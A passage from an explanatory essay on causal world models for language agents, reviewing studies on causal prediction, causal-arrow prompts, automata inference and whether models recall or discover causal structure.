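| Test | With the causal model | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: predict 1 step | 95.4% | 39.1% |
| Traffic: predict 8 steps | 75.8% | 0.5% |
| Kitchen: predict 1 step | 82.4% | 48.2% |
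| Kitchen: predict 4 steps | 63.0% | 11.0% |
| Traffic: reach a goal up to 8 steps away | 42% | 6% |
| Kitchen: reach a goal up to 4 steps away | 44% | 11% |

These gaps do not show how much the causal structure contributed, because the causal model for the traffic grid had trained on a million images of that grid, while the language model was given a description of the rules and two examples. A non-causal network trained on the same images would be a fairer comparison. LLaMA 3 was also small even for 2024, so the gap might be much narrower with a current model.

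The causal model was worse at predicting what happens when the agent picks something up (43.1% against 69.2%). Gkountouras and colleagues suggest this is partly because the model treats an object's three coordinates as independent. The method also needs a lot of data. With 15,000 traffic images instead of a million, the learned variables' average R² with the true ones fell from 0.99 to 0.60.

A sentence is easier to read than a list of numbers, but it can hide errors. If the predictor puts the blue car in the wrong cell, the sentence is just as fluent, and it doesn't show how certain the program is.

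### Payment, inventory and shipment

Many language agents work with business software instead of images, so most of their variables already have names. They still need to know how actions in one part of the system affect another. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, give the example of an online shop with separate modules for payments, inventory and shipments. Its log shows that payment comes before shipment, but the order of events has at least three possible explanations:

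- Payment authorises shipment directly.
- Payment causes the inventory module to reserve stock, and the reservation leads to shipment.
- A hidden trigger, such as a manager's approval, leads to both payment and shipment.

Some invented numbers show why the log cannot settle this. Suppose 60% of orders are paid, and the shop ships 90% of the paid orders and 10% of the rest. Stock is reserved for exactly the orders that are paid. All three explanations can produce this log, but they predict different results if an agent marks randomly chosen orders as paid:

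| Explanation | Shipped if the agent marks the order as paid | Shipped if it also blocks the stock reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct authorisation | 90% | 90% |
| Through inventory | 90% | 10% |
| Hidden trigger | 58% | 58% |

Under the third explanation, marking an order as paid has no effect, so the shop ships 58% of these orders, which is its overall rate (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%). An agent that trusted the log would expect 90% of them to ship.

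Song and Cai prove a general version of this. If a hidden common cause makes the observed average differ from the average under an intervention, a predictor fitted to the log has an extra squared error equal to the average squared difference between the two, and more data does not reduce it. In the shop example, the extra error is (0.90 − 0.58)² ≈ 0.10. Errors can also build up as one module passes information to the next. With a 6% chance of error at each of nine hand-overs, the chance of at least one error is 43%.

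FedCausalCompose is designed to learn the arrows between modules by matching an action in one module with a response in another. If each attempt has a 48% chance of producing a match, 12 attempts per arrow give at least a 95% chance of detecting every arrow in a system with 14. This calculation counts a single match as enough to detect an arrow, so it doesn't account for false arrows.

Simulations agree with the theory, but they favour the causal model because only it has access to the hidden cause. The hidden cause's average also changes between the ordinary data and the interventions. An intervention such as marking an order as paid would not change how often managers approve orders, so the simulations partly test a change in the environment, not an intervention alone.

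An agent that can look up the rules may not have to experiment. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* reports that when a company can change its software's rules, reading them at the time of use is more robust than learning them from old records. This would solve the shipment problem if the rule is written down in full, but a manager's informal approval might not be recorded.

### Giving an agent a list of arrows

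Song and Cai gave language agents three kinds of prompt: one based on the observed order of events, one with causal arrows recovered from data, and one with the correct causal arrows.

The clearest evidence that the arrows help comes from APIBank, a test in which agents call software tools. Success rose from 3.6% to 4.6% with recovered arrows and to 5.7% with the correct ones. If the researchers divided their 582 evaluations equally among the three prompts, these percentages correspond to 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 194. Chance could easily produce such a difference, and the agents failed at nearly every task with all three prompts.

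In retail conversations, the causal graph's arrows lowered the agents' success rate by 25 percentage points on one set of tasks and 10 on another. When the researchers added a short instruction to stay focused on the customer's main goal, the arrows raised the success rate instead.

In ALFWorld, a household game described in text, Song and Cai varied how many of the listed causal arrows were correct. As the correct share rose from none to all, the success rate was 30%, 45%, 20%, 35% and 40%, with no clear trend (p = 0.75). They conclude that agents in dialogue and narrative settings often ignore a bare list of arrows unless the prompt makes it relevant to the decision.

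This explanation fits ALFWorld better than the retail results. If the retail agents had ignored the list, it should not have lowered their success so much. The list may have distracted them, and the added instruction about the customer's goal may have reduced the distraction without making the arrows more useful. In ALFWorld, the agents may also have known enough about kitchens and cupboards to do without the arrows.

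Song and Cai present the experiments as clues to how agents use causal information rather than as firm measurements. They ran most tests only once, and the margins of error range from about 7 to 21 percentage points. They also chose the modules themselves and decided which arrows counted as correct.

A graph in the prompt is therefore weak evidence to an overseer about how the agent decides. The agent can have an accurate graph and still base its actions on something else, unlike Wang and colleagues' agent, which plans with its graph.

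### Finding hidden states by experiment

Household and shopping tasks make it hard to tell whether an agent has learned how a system works or already knew. Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, avoid this problem by generating unfamiliar systems. Each is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads a word letter by letter, moves between a fixed number of hidden states, and accepts or rejects the word.

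A machine that accepts every word containing a "b" needs only two states, "no b yet" and "b seen". The agent can query whether the machine accepts a particular word, or it can submit a guess of the whole machine. If the guess is wrong, the agent receives a word that the guessed machine and the real one classify differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved this example with three guesses. Two classic algorithms designed for the task, L* and TTT, needed six and nine queries.

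The language models did much worse on larger machines, while the classic algorithms solved every machine. With four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 85% of the time, and models that did not reason step by step never succeeded. With eight or nine states, no model succeeded more than 25% of the time, and even when Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded, it used 46% more queries than TTT.

Eight states is a small number, since three independent on/off switches already have eight combinations. But a person would describe the switches as three variables, and an agent might find them easier than an arbitrary machine with eight unnamed states. Stronger models have appeared since the study came out in June 2026, so the exact point at which success collapses may have moved.

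Menaged and colleagues also examined why the agents failed. In some runs, the agent had not asked the right questions. In others, its questions had produced enough information for a standard algorithm to identify the machine, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion. Agents also lost track of what they had learned. After about 60 queries, even the most consistent model used roughly one query in five to ask for something that earlier answers already implied.

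An overseer could use the same check by running a standard algorithm on an agent's log and comparing the result with the agent's own account. Another option is to divide the work from the start. In *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026), a language model guides the simplification of an agent's behaviour, and automata learning is used to discover the agent's strategy.

### Recalling causes or discovering them

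A common objection is that language models recall causal facts from their training instead of discovering them in the data. COAT's medical test supports this objection. The task was to find the causes of a shoulder condition. The true graph contains six, counting both direct and indirect causes. Given only a description of the task, GPT-4 listed five of them and six false ones. COAT with GPT-4 found all six and listed only three false ones. The data helped, mostly by removing wrong suggestions, but GPT-4 produced most of the right answers without any records. Given only the description, Mistral Medium did as well as COAT with GPT-4.

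Recall becomes a problem when the world is unusual. In another version of the apple test, Liu and colleagues changed the causal graph and had language models decide how two variables were related by reasoning about sample reviews. In one version, an apple's market potential affects its rating, although one would expect the reverse. The table shows how often the models got the ends of the link right:

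| Method | Taste affects rating | Hidden common cause of taste and rating | Market potential affects rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3, COAT | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, COAT | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GLM-4-Plus, reasoning | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| GLM-4-Plus, COAT | 60% | 100% | 70% |

DeepSeek-V3's results support the objection, since it reasoned well when the graph matched common sense and poorly when it did not. GLM-4-Plus's results do not, because it did slightly better on the reversed graph than on the expected one. Each average comes from only a few runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

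One reply is that recall does no harm if the program treats the recalled variables as suggestions and tests them. Human experts also choose variables from what they already know. But COAT tests only the variables the model proposes, so it can reject a familiar variable that doesn't matter in the present data and still miss an unfamiliar one that does. The poorly explained examples can show that something is missing, but the model still has to propose the missing variable.

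A language model can also recall causal information that the data lack. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) proves that the standard ways of training or prompting a language model produce predictors that cannot distinguish causal graphs with similar observational data. If a model still gets an arrow's direction right when those data cannot settle it, it may have relied on the variables' names. This is often useful, since names like "rain" and "wet street" leave little doubt about the direction. But if the recalled direction is wrong, the same observational data will not reveal the mistake, and finding it requires an intervention.

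The automata study is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. The machines were newly generated, so the agents could not have memorised the answers, yet the best model solved most of the small ones. The agents did not copy the classic algorithms either, since none of them ever produced the same sequence of queries as a classic algorithm. Language agents can therefore discover some hidden structure by experiment, but much less reliably than their fluent answers about familiar systems might suggest.

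An overseer could test for recall by replacing the variables' names with meaningless labels and running the program again. Arrows that depend only on the numbers should stay the same. Arrows that change depended at least partly on the names, so the overseer should check those by experiment.
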